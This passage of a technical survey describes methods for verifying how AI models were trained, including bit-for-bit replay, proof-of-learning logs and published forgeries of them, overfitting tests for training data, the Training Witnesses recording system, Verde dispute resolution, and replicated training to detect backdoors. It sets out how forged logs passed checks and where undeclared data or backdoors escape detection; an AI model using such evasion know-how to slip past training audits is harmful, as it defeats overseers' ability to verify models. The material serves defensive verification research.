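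ByteDance's developers take a more limited approach in *OpGuard*. They consider determinism throughout the software too demanding for production, so they fix what they can, including random numbers, data order and choice of kernels, and treat any remaining difference as a likely bug. They built the system because of cases like a run on a thousand GPUs in which engineers spent five days looking for the cause of a warning. The cause was a faulty kernel that occasionally corrupted a few rows of a table on one GPU. In eight months of use, the system helped diagnose 20 faults. It could often match runs bit for bit even when they used different software versions or training frameworks, which suggests that a verifier may not always need an exact copy of the trainer's software.

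OPEN-1B is meant to be reproducible on other kinds of hardware too. Gensyn, a company that builds tools for decentralised training, trained this 1.6-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn's software fixes the order of every sum, including sums across the 48 GPUs used for training, and applies one convention wherever chips differ. It also computes each random number from the seed and a position, so the numbers stay the same however the work is divided. A single GPU, or even an ordinary processor, can therefore do the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and get the same bits. Gensyn has published the data, the training code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step.

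However, Donaghy and colleagues say the library that performs these operations is proprietary. If auditors cannot read its source code, they could miss a hidden flaw in it, just as rebuilders who share a corrupted compiler could miss the corruption.

### Sharing rounding decisions

An earlier method lets the trainer and the verifier use different GPUs without fixing the order of their additions. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, considered a client who pays a company to train a model, becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the run. Their method works as follows:

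1. The trainer computes each layer with 64-bit numbers and rounds the results to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them.
2. Sometimes a result lies almost exactly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and one GPU rounds up while another rounds down. The trainer therefore keeps a log that says "up", "down" or "ignore" for every value, with a direction only for values near a halfway point.
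3. The verifier repeats the training and follows the log wherever its own rounding differs.

The team trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2. The trainer and the auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU. When they used rounding without the log, the two models diverged. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

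The main drawback is storage. After compression, the log took up 91 to 96 megabytes per step for ResNet-50 and 18 to 20 for GPT-2. ResNet-50, a very small model, trained for about 78,000 steps (100 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 64), so its complete log would take up about 7 terabytes. The auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of the entries, but the team had no way to predict which ones.

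The log also gives a dishonest trainer some influence over the result, because the auditor copies the trainer's choices. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could choose only between models that differ in a few roundings, and so could not insert an arbitrary backdoor. The auditor made no more than about 25 corrections per step, but across 78,000 steps that could amount to nearly two million choices. The team calls for more research on this.

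Nobody appears to have used the method on a large modern model, and it did not yet cover training across many machines. It also requires more precise arithmetic than the finished model needs, while companies now train in 8-bit and even 4-bit formats to save money.

### Imitating the GPU on an ordinary processor

In Hawkeye, the verifier runs a program on an ordinary processor (CPU) to imitate the Tensor Cores of the trainer's GPU, including their rounding errors. The trainer's kernels stay unchanged.

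To write this program, Badash and colleagues ran carefully chosen numbers through the Tensor Cores and worked out from the results how the cores do arithmetic. For example, they had the chip add 1, −1 and a third number, and made the third number smaller until it no longer appeared in the result. On NVIDIA's Ampere GPUs it still appeared down to 2^−24, which showed how many digits the chip keeps. Other tests showed the order of addition, the direction of rounding, when the chip converts a sum back to standard form, and how it handles numbers close to zero.

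The tests showed that GPU generations differ in how they add numbers. Each entry in the small matrix products the team studied is the sum of 16 products and a starting value. With 16-bit numbers, an Ampere chip first adds the starting value and eight of the products, then adds the other eight. The newer Hopper generation, which includes the H100, adds everything in one stage and keeps one more binary digit. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest number. The team found that Lovelace chips add in the same way as Ampere chips. In the team's own example, however, a Lovelace chip (the L40S) and an Ampere chip (the A100) give different results, which is hard to explain unless the two ran different kernels.

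The program matched the real hardware in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices that the team tried. The simulators cover two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, and one 8-bit format, but not every combination of format and GPU.

This adds almost no work for the trainer, but it is very slow for the verifier. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple laptop-class processor. An H100 running at its nominal peak of about 10^15 operations per second would need about 0.14 milliseconds, roughly 300,000 times less. The matrix multiplications in a single training step of OPEN-1B would take the Apple processor more than half a year. Badash and colleagues expect a faster version to be possible, including one that runs on GPUs.

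Hawkeye also cannot yet replay training. It imitates matrix multiplication but not complete attention operations, which a language model uses to relate each token to earlier ones, and it has not been built into a working model. It covers only NVIDIA GPUs. The verifier must know which GPU the trainer used and the order in which the software combined the small matrix products.

### Adding without rounding

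Very short number formats make another remedy practical. In the 4-bit format that Rhyner and colleagues use, each number is one of a few simple values multiplied by a power of two that 32 neighbouring numbers share. All the products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of one small unit. Suppose that, in this unit, the products are x₁, x₂ and so on. If

|x₁| + |x₂| + … < 2^24,

then no subtotal can exceed the 24 binary digits that the GPU keeps. The GPU never rounds, and every order gives the same answer, just as the order does not matter when adding whole cents.

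CertiSum estimates the left-hand side from summary figures for each row of the matrices. If it can't confirm that the sum is safe, it recomputes the result with a slower exact method. In a test on web text, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of results. For attention and most of the calculations that correct the weights, the program skips the estimate and uses the exact method.

An 8-billion-weight model trained this way was identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs after 200 steps, on one GPU and on four. It also stayed identical on AMD GPUs when the number of GPUs and the division of work changed every 40 steps. These tests show that different manufacturers' chips can produce identical results, but they were short and used at most four GPUs, so they don't show that the method would work for months on thousands of GPUs.

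### What repeatable training costs now

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much determinism slows training, as groundwork for a proposed proof system. They trained a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, with each GPU storing part of the weights and processing part of the batch. Determinism made each step 1.6% slower for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower for 4,096 and 8.2% slower for 8,192. Most of the delay came from the backward pass of attention.

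*DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic attention reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. This is compatible with these figures because attention is only one part of a training step. The paper's improved scheduling makes the backward pass of deterministic attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

Tensor parallelism is harder to repeat bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the usual fast method of summing results across GPUs in one machine was not deterministic for messages above 128 megabytes. Two deterministic settings reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%. They estimate that the faster setting could add 6% to 10% to the time per step, but suggest that the effect may be small because GPUs can compute while they communicate. They have not tested this on a full training run. They propose a special kernel to avoid the bandwidth loss.

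The overheads below are relative to ordinary training, but each team used its own baseline, so only large differences are meaningful. The figure for Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large models, comes from Rhyner and colleagues.

| Method | Where results match | Largest test | Extra cost for the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Same GPUs and division of work | Not given | 2% |
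| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Same GPUs and division of work | 7 billion weights, 8 GPUs | 1.6% to 8.2% |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 117 million weights | 20% to 40%, plus storage |
| Rhyner and colleagues | AMD and NVIDIA, different divisions of work | 14 billion weights, 4 GPUs | 11.8% to 60.5% with larger inputs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 1.6 billion weights, 48 GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times the running time |

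Deterministic training on a fixed set of machines now adds little enough overhead for routine use, at least without tensor parallelism. Getting identical results across different hardware adds much more. OPEN-1B's slowdown relative to ordinary PyTorch fell from 6.8 times on one machine to 5.2 times on six, mainly because PyTorch itself slowed down on Gensyn's slow network. The 5.2 figure excludes the hashing of every step, which raised the slowdown on six machines to about 6.7 times. Gensyn had to use 8-bit numbers to keep the slowdown this low, since its 16-bit version was about 12 times slower than PyTorch on one machine. After 400 billion tokens, the model's prediction error was about 0.2 nats worse than that of a 16-bit PyTorch model with the same design and data.

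Reinforcement learning adds a further slowdown because the model generates text during training. One program usually generates the text and another trains on it, and the two may assign different probabilities to the same words. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic text generation was about 34% slower than normal, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes a method that makes the two programs' probabilities match even if they divide the model among different numbers of GPUs. To replay post-training, a verifier would need either matching probabilities or a complete record of the generated text.

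### What a verifier can learn from an exact match

If a rerun must match exactly, a dishonest trainer can't pass off changes to the training as numerical error. The verifier can also compare hashes instead of billions of weights. If the two parties disagree about the final model, they can compare hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through the part that contains the first difference, and so on. Srivastava and colleagues use a Merkle tree for this search. For a run of 85,000 steps, about as long as OPEN-1B's, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first step on which the parties disagree.

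Somebody still has to replay the training, and at the speed Gensyn measured, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for one step of OPEN-1B and almost two and a half years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps. It publishes checkpoints only every 100 steps, so a volunteer checking a step just before a checkpoint would apparently have to replay all the steps since the previous one, which would take about a day on an H100. Donaghy and colleagues write that their method guarantees the model was trained exactly as declared, but this is true only once honest auditors have checked every step.

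Secret inputs are still the greater obstacle for commercial models. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme works only if the trainer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

Replay also can't show that the trainer described the data truthfully. If a trainer says that a collection contains only licensed text, an exact match confirms that the run used that collection, but not that the text is licensed. If different types of hardware give the same result, a match doesn't show which chips did the original training.

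## Training logs that can be spot-checked

A verifier who cannot repeat a whole training run can ask the trainer for a log of it and replay only some of the steps. These spot checks work if the trainer cannot predict which steps the verifier will pick, and if replaying a false step always exposes it. The first published scheme met neither condition.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a log for two situations. In one, two parties claim to own the same model, and only the party that trained it should be able to show how it came about. In the other, a company spreads training over machines it does not control and wants evidence that they did the work. The trainer keeps its usual training method and records four things:

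- a copy of the weights every k steps
- which examples went into each batch
- hashes of those examples
- the settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it with a timestamp. This stops anyone else from copying the log and claiming to have made it first. A trainer with private data can withhold the examples until the verifier asks for particular ones. The hashes prevent it from substituting others.

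The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the declared random distribution. Weights stop looking random very soon after training starts. ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, failed the test after seven steps on average, when it was still barely better than guessing. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs its own log.

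Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between each saved copy and the next. It replays only the segments with the largest changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged log to contain sudden jumps. Suppose a segment begins with the logged weights W_t and ends with W_{t+k}. The verifier loads W_t, runs k steps on the logged examples and obtains its own result, W′_{t+k}. It accepts the segment if

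d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d is a measure of the distance between two sets of weights and δ is the tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than the rounding differences between honest runs on different GPUs. It also has to be much smaller than the distance between two models that people trained separately on the same data, or the log of one model could pass as the log of another.

The tests suggested a wide gap between these limits. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20 and the larger ResNet-50 for 78,000 steps each. When they replayed ResNet-20 one step at a time, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two separately trained models. When they replayed the whole run, the error was 95.5%, so the copy differed from the original almost as much as a separately trained model would. PyTorch's deterministic operations reduced the whole-run error to 57%, but they slowed training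 considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Replaying short segments keeps the errors from building up.

Trainers often save a copy of the weights after each pass through the data anyway, and Jia and colleagues found that this was frequent enough to keep the error well below the distance between separate models. But each segment between copies is then a full pass, so a verifier who replays one segment per pass replays the entire run. Even with a copy every 100 steps, replaying one segment per pass would still take about a quarter of the original computation.

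### Forged logs that passed

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training the model, but they analysed only particular strategies, such as working backwards from the finished weights. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) produced false logs for image classifiers on three datasets. In most of their settings, the false logs took less time to make than honest training and gave smaller replay errors than the honest logs. This was true even when they made the false logs on the weakest of four GPUs and the honest ones on the strongest. Their results contradict the assumption that a forger with only the finished weights and the training data has no shortcut.

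Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that Zhang's result depended on a generous tolerance. On one dataset, the forgery stopped working when the verifier made both the segments and the tolerance ten times smaller. But Fang's team, which included several of the scheme's inventors, then showed that two of its basic assumptions were wrong:

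- **One fixed tolerance suits the whole run.** Honest rounding differences vary during training, so a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest step is too wide for some of them. False logs passed even when the verifier replayed every segment, and they cost almost no computing to make.
- **The largest changes represent the rest.** When the verifier replayed the five largest changes in each pass, false logs always got through, although most of their contents were invalid.

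Fang and colleagues suggested setting the tolerance in proportion to the size of each change. This rejected all the forgeries known at the time, but they could not prove that it would reject new ones.

A third assumption, which has held up so far, is that nobody can use the finished weights to find, with less computation than training takes, a different but genuine sequence of training steps that leads to the same model. Repeating the training is very unlikely to produce the same weights by chance. When Fang's team trained ResNet-20 several times with the same data and different random numbers, the finished models were on average 71.5 units apart, while their weights were about 55.5 units from zero. Whether another method could find such a sequence with less computation is an open question in learning theory.

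*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a forgery-resistant version of proof-of-learning as future work. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in replay-based schemes. They also defeated a newer kind of check that uses only statistics of the logged weights.

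Their own proposal does not require the training data. The verifier creates artificial data that would move the weights along the logged path, trains new models on it, and measures their accuracy on real test data. Only a genuine log, not a forged one, should lead to realistic artificial data. The verifier then awards the model to the claimant whose log gives the highest accuracy. This suits an ownership dispute, where there are rival logs to compare. A regulator could not use it to find out whether a trainer with no rival had left something out of its list of data.

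Bit-for-bit replay, which has become much more practical since 2021, would remove the tolerance altogether. Choosing segments at random would also keep a forger from knowing which ones to make genuine, though small frauds would still often go undetected.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a harder problem than ownership disputes. In those disputes, a log is good enough if forging it costs more than training the model. But a trainer may be willing to pay more than that to hide something from a government, such as the fact that a model learned from texts on cyber-attacks. In the paper's scheme, the verifier receives the data, code and checkpoints in confidence. It first checks the whole log with tests that take less compute than replaying training, and can then replay suspicious segments.

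The scheme takes most of the choice of random numbers away from the trainer. Before training, the trainer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes, adds a short number r and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items, and ∘ means string concatenation. The trainer may choose the 32-bit value r, so that it can try several runs on the same data. A public program uses the result, s, as the seed to generate the starting weights and the order of the data.

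If the trainer changes one character in one document, it gets different starting weights and a completely different order. It cannot tailor an example to have a particular effect on particular weights, because it has to fix the examples before it knows which weights they will update. A verifier who has the hashes can recompute the seed. The trainer must also leave the last items in the order out of training, which gives the verifier a comparison set the trainer did not pick. The fixed seed partly meets the demand by Goldwasser and colleagues that a verifier know where the random numbers came from.

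The other new test relies on overfitting. For a short time after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text unusually well. Choi and colleagues measure this for a document d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average loss on the comparison set − loss on d.

A high value of M means that the model predicts d better than similar texts it has not trained on. On average, M for a segment was highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, and then gradually fell. The verifier checks whether the peaks appear at the checkpoints expected from the log. This only requires running the model on a small sample of the documents, which takes much less compute than training.

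The verifier can also estimate how much of the declared data the trainer skipped. It calculates how much M rose between two checkpoints for each document in the comparison set, and finds the value that separates the lowest 10% from the rest. Few documents that the model trained on should fall below this value. About 10% of skipped documents should, because they should behave like the comparison set. If 2% of the declared documents fall below the value, the trainer can have skipped at most about 2/10, or 20%, of them. The true share may be much smaller, so a high estimate is a reason to replay the segment but doesn't prove fraud.

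Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The overfitting was clearer in larger models and weaker towards the end of training, when the program makes smaller adjustments to the weights. The table gives the results for false logs of GPT-2 runs.

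| False log | Overfitting test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Detected, because the model had no trace of the earlier data | Sudden jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints | Detected | None in the model's prediction error |
| 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data skipped | Detected, even at 5% | Replay can confirm it |
| Undeclared data added to one segment (5% program code or 50% similar text) | Missed | Jump in the weights, and a mismatch on replay |

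With a 1% sample of the documents, the new tests use 1.3% as much computing as the training run, not counting any replay. Choi and colleagues report that their methods deal with all the practical forgeries published by then, but they do not claim to have proved the methods secure.

The last row of the table shows the main weakness. A verifier can test for overfitting only on texts it has, so it cannot find undeclared ones this way. Replay can reveal them, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. The smallest addition in these tests was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. That is roughly 60 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to create a backdoor.

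Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer could add a modest amount of data to a few segments undetected, so their method cannot yet rule out copyright violations or backdoors. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. It does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces some of its training data during the run and the trainer cannot hash that data beforehand.

The verifier also needs hardware that can replay a segment of the run. Choi and colleagues suggest that if it has none, the trainer could repeat the segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would apply the low-compute tests to the new checkpoints, and the process would repeat until the remaining pieces were small enough for the verifier to replay. To protect trade secrets, this could take place on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

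### Training Witnesses

Replay takes a lot of computation when checkpoints are far apart, but saving the weights after every update would take too much storage. For a model with 2 billion weights and a run of 85,000 steps, about as long as OPEN-1B's, the copies would take up nearly 700 terabytes. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead save a short fingerprint of the weights after each update. They want readers of research papers to be able to confirm what a model was trained on without repeating the training.

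The trainer adds a few lines to its code, and a recording program then runs alongside the training on the trainer's own computers. It works as follows:

1. At the start, the program records a single-use number for the session, a hash of the starting weights and optimiser state, and a hash of the training function, which is the code that performs one update.
2. Before each update, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state and hashes of the batch.
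3. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and the new hash of the optimiser's state.
4. It calculates a random number from these entries and the previous record. In about 1% of cases, this number selects the update for replay.
5. It runs the declared function again on the inputs of a selected update. It then compares the fingerprint, the complete optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight with the original result.
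6. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the new one, so that any later change breaks the chain.

The trainer must commit to the result of an update before anyone knows whether the program will replay that update, so the trainer can't choose to be honest only when it expects a check. Each signing key is valid for one record, and the program derives the next key from it with a one-way calculation. Someone who stole the current key therefore couldn't recover the earlier keys and re-sign earlier records.

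The replay takes place on the trainer's own machines during the run, so differences between types of GPU matter much less than they did for Jia's verifier, as long as the same machine gives the same result twice. The verifier checks the signatures, the chain, the random selection and the replay results that the recording program reports, without repeating any training itself. One core of an ordinary processor is enough for this. When the trainer releases the model, the verifier computes the fingerprint and hash of the released weights and looks for them in the record.

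A dishonest trainer might try to hide data inside the training function. The system therefore exports the function as a compiled program that can read only its declared inputs. It also measures the program's size, because a large hidden dataset would make the program unusually large.

### Fingerprints for weights and data

To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed random matrix Q that has far fewer columns than rows. This is called a projection. The program then hashes the product θQ. If somebody changes the weights by δ, the projection stays the same only if

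δQ = 0.

A random projection Q with l columns will almost certainly reveal a change δ unless δ alters at least l + 1 weights in every row it touches. For example, a projection that reduces each row of 2,000 weights to 20 numbers will reveal any change to 20 or fewer weights in a row. Any change it misses must involve more weights, so checking a single random weight is more likely to find it.

The program makes two kinds of hash for the data. An ordinary secure hash of the batch feeds into the random selection of updates. The other kind covers every sequence of L consecutive tokens in the batch. If the tokens have the numbers d₁ to d_L, the hash is

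h = d₁a^(L−1) + d₂a^(L−2) + … + d_L (mod p),

where a is a fixed number and p is a large prime. To move along by one token, the program removes the first term, multiplies the rest by a and adds the next token. It can therefore process long texts quickly.

To check whether the developer trained on a particular passage, a verifier hashes the passage in the same way and searches the record for those hashes. If they are missing, the recorded data did not include the passage. An evaluator could use this to confirm that a developer had not trained on the test questions, even if the developer published only the weights and the record. If the developer also publishes the training data, the verifier can check the complete declared dataset.

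The search finds only exact sequences of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase or a passage shorter than L. A negative answer is also meaningful only if the record is complete, which the verifier has to infer from the replays. These hashes, like any bare hashes, do not fully hide the data.

Liu and Sharma have set up a public website that receives and checks these records during training. It also compares the hashes with those of known text collections and displays the share of the training data that matches.

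### Detection rates and overhead

Liu and Sharma tested the complete system by secretly replacing, adding and removing training sequences. The system detected these changes with near certainty by replaying 1% of the updates, at every level that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. The measured detection rates matched the predicted ones almost exactly. However, they spread the changes evenly over the run, and a 1% check would usually miss undeclared data confined to a few updates.

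The 2023 method had lower detection rates and could not reliably detect added data. The comparison appears to include the statistical test by Choi and colleagues but not the replay of suspicious segments that they recommend for this case. Liu and Sharma also found their system much faster than one by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia that copies the full state of the model for replay.

In other tests, random changes across the weights of a 100-million-weight model almost always altered its fingerprint. The researchers also tried to change how a finished model of this size responded to selected texts while keeping its fingerprint and other behaviour the same. All the altered models whose results they plotted could be detected from their fingerprints. Some changes to individual parts of the network went undetected, but they had almost no effect on the model's output.

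The speed tests covered models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights. The largest model ran on two H100 GPUs with tensor parallelism. Recording increased training time by at most 19% and GPU memory use by at most 11%.

Most of the extra time goes into writing the records and copying the optimiser's state to ordinary memory in case the program selects the update for replay. Much of the copying can happen while GPUs that share a model are exchanging data, which they do in each step. A trainer could also copy the state less often and, when an update is selected, replay from the last copy. If copying takes as long as replaying one update, and the program selects 1% of updates, copying about every 14 updates adds the least time.

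These overheads are low enough for routine use in research. But Liu and Sharma measured them on at most two GPUs and over 100 million tokens, 1/4,000 of the number used to train OPEN-1B. Long runs on thousands of GPUs often stop because of hardware faults and resume from a checkpoint. The security proof assumes that the verifier rejects any run that the trainer aborts, so a large-scale version would need a way to tell honest restarts from attempts to escape detection.

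### What the mathematical guarantee covers

Liu and Sharma prove that an honest trainer can always produce a valid record. For a dishonest one, they prove that a single false update escapes with a probability of at most about

1 − p × g/N,

where p is the share of updates that the program replays, N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that a change must affect to get past the fingerprint. This is a weak guarantee for a large model. If N is 2 billion, p is 1% and g is 21, the chance of catching the false update could be as low as one in 10 billion.

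That figure describes the worst case, in which the trainer alters the weights to fool the fingerprint but leaves the optimiser's state correct. Training on undeclared data would normally change the optimiser's state too, and the replay compares all of it. In that case, the proof guarantees the full 1% chance for each false update, which agrees with the experiments. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so only the experiments show how well the fingerprint works with rounding.

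A dishonest trainer might repeat a run until the random checks happened to miss every false update. The proof excludes this by assuming that the verifier registers each attempt and counts abandoned ones as failures. Liu and Sharma add that repeating the run would be impractical because it would take about 100 full attempts on average to succeed. But their formula gives that figure only for a run with about 460 false updates, and a trainer with ten false updates would usually succeed on the first attempt.

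### A program that the trainer must not be able to alter

The recording program runs on computers where the trainer controls the training script, the data, the memory and the storage. To protect the program's secret keys, Liu and Sharma put them in an obfuscated virtual machine, which is software scrambled so thoroughly that the person running it should not be able to work out what it does. Their most important assumption is that the trainer cannot imitate this software, extract its code or change it without invalidating the record.

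Nearly everything else depends on the assumption that the trainer cannot forge the obfuscated software's output. The software creates the signatures and keeps the selection of updates to replay unpredictable. It also confirms that each update starts from the weights the previous one produced, and that the replays gave the reported results. If a trainer could forge its output, a valid signature would no longer show that any replay had taken place. Replaying 10% of the updates instead of 1% would not help, because the verifier would still rely on the same software to report the results. The verifiers in the schemes of Jia and Choi avoid this problem by replaying updates themselves, but they need suitable hardware and access to the data.

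There is little evidence so far that the assumption is safe. Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to make the software produce a valid but false record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise, say it was not a full professional audit, and do not claim that the software is completely secure. A company with a security team and several months to work on it would be a much more serious opponent. Some of the checks also run in the same Python environment as the trainer's own code, where they describe their protection against interference as "best-effort".

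The slower alternative is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, which runs a program and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. A trainer could not forge this proof even with full control of the computer, provided that the underlying cryptography is sound. The security theorems assume a link of this kind between the recording program and its trusted core. Liu and Sharma replaced that link with the obfuscated software to make the system fast, so the theorems do not apply to the version with the published overheads of 1.19 and 1.11 times.

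### Stages that the record leaves out

Training Witnesses covers only the updates that turn one set of weights into the next. The record, like an exact replay, can show that a batch contained certain tokens, but not whether the trainer had a licence to use them or which person or model wrote them.

The system also does not verify the weights at the start of the run, which Liu and Sharma expect the verifier to inspect. This is reasonable for random starting weights, which should pass a statistical test like Jia's, but inspection cannot rule out a backdoor in an existing model. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model could therefore have a flawless record and still pass on a backdoor from the original. The verifier would need a record of the original model's training as well.

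Trainers can have the system record the inputs and outputs of an evaluation, but the website does not check how they calculated the scores. The record also does not prove which chips did the training or how many there were. After the model is released, the record helps only people who have the weights and can calculate the fingerprint, which excludes customers who use the model through an online service.

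## Comparing trainers that do not trust each other

A verifier doesn't have to rely on software inside the trainer's computers if someone else repeats the training. Wheeler checked a compiler with an unrelated second compiler, and several groups have tried similar systems for training. They compare the results of trainers who have no reason to trust one another, and treat a disagreement as a sign that someone deviated from the agreed training. Most of these systems are for clients who own their data and rent computing from companies they do not fully trust.

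### Verde: finding the first disputed operation

A client could give the same job to three trainers and accept the model that at least two of them return, but this fails if two cheat in the same way. A method called refereed delegation needs only one honest trainer. The idea of a weak verifier who questions two competing experts goes back to work from the late 1980s, according to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026). Canetti and two other colleagues later developed the idea into a practical method for ordinary computer programs.

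If two trainers start with the same weights and finish with different ones, their results must first differ at some step. A referee, who may be the client, can find this step by comparing checkpoint hashes and repeatedly halving the disputed part of the run, as in Srivastava's search. Twenty rounds are enough for a run of a million steps, since 2^20 = 1,048,576.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. Most of the researchers were at Gensyn, the company that later trained OPEN-1B. Hashes are short, so each trainer can send up to about 100 at once, which reduces the number of rounds. With 100 per round, three rounds are enough for a million steps, because 100³ = 1,000,000.

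The trainers do not need to store a checkpoint for every step. When a dispute arises, they rerun the disputed segment and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. If they save N checkpoints in each round, the reruns add up to

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

of the original run. This is about 5% for N = 20 and 1% for N = 100. For a model with 8 billion weights, 100 checkpoints take up a few terabytes, or about three times as much with the state of Adam, a common optimiser.

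A single step of a large model may still be too much work for the referee, so Verde narrows the dispute further:

1. Each trainer lists every operation in the disputed step, in an agreed order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash that the trainer sent earlier is the root of a Merkle tree over this list, so the trainer cannot change the list now.
2. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
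3. If the trainers describe different operations, the referee checks which one matches the client's model. If the inputs differ, it checks where they came from, using the starting checkpoint or an earlier operation on which both trainers agree.
4. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

Only the last case requires the referee to do some of the model's arithmetic, which takes about a hundredth of the computing used to run the model. A person with a computer can handle this, but it is a lot of computing for a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and could replace a human referee. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that Verde is not directly suitable for smart contracts, because the referee must hold the whole program and perform operations as large as a matrix multiplication.

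If at least one trainer is honest, the referee will accept the correct result and can prove the others wrong. A dishonest trainer therefore can't frame an honest one. If all the trainers are dishonest and return different results, the referee will accept one wrong result and reject the rest. If they all return the same wrong result, there is no dispute for the referee to check.

### The cost of exact agreement

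Verde also requires honest trainers to produce identical numbers, which ordinary GPU software does not guarantee across different chips. Arun's team therefore wrote RepOps, the library of fixed-order operations that Gensyn later used for OPEN-1B. When RepOps multiplies matrices, the GPU can calculate the entries of the result in any order or all at once, but it must add the products within each entry one after another in a fixed order.

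For large matrices, this took about 35% longer than NVIDIA's software on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, and 60% to 70% longer on an RTX 3090. The table gives the extra time for training complete models.

| Model | Extra time on a T4 | Extra time on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | 258% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 374% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights, fine-tuning only | Not tested | 126% |

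The client also pays at least two trainers. At the best rate in the table, two trainers together use 3.3 times as much computing as one ordinary run. The tests in the table used one GPU at a time and 32-bit numbers. With the slowdown that Gensyn later measured for OPEN-1B, two trainers would use 10 to 14 times as much computing as an ordinary run.

*TAO* (2025) avoids most of this overhead by accepting small differences between results. It also narrows a dispute to part of the computation, but each party uses its GPU's normal software, and a result passes if it falls within calculated or measured limits on rounding error. It added about 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. That figure is for running a finished model, where errors have less chance to build up than over thousands of training steps.

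### Replicate Training To Detect: looking for the outlier

Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) went further in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* and did not require honest trainers to agree closely. In their method, Replicate Training To Detect, one cloud provider does the whole training run in segments and returns the weights after each one. The client also sends a random selection of segments to other providers. Each provider working on a segment starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of steps.

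The honest providers' models should behave alike, even if the providers processed the data in different orders. A provider that plants a backdoor teaches its model an additional behaviour, so its model should differ from the others in a way the client can detect without knowing anything about the trigger.

The result depends on how the client measures the difference between two models. Comparing their weights is unreliable, because models with nearly the same weights can behave differently. Jia's team prefers a measure called Zest, which compares behaviour:

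1. The client takes some sample inputs, such as photographs, and makes many copies of each with different parts hidden.
2. It records how each model classifies the copies.
3. For each original input, it fits a simple linear formula that shows how much each part influences the model's answer.
4. It joins the numbers from all the formulas into a signature for the model, and measures the distance between the signatures of two models.

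In the main experiments, eight of the 16 providers were honest and the other eight had each planted a different backdoor. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, and in 28 of these both models come from honest providers. The client does not know which pairs these are, but it expects the distances between their models to be nearly equal. It therefore looks for the 28 distances that are closest in value, and uses a statistical test to decide whether a provider's distances fit that group.

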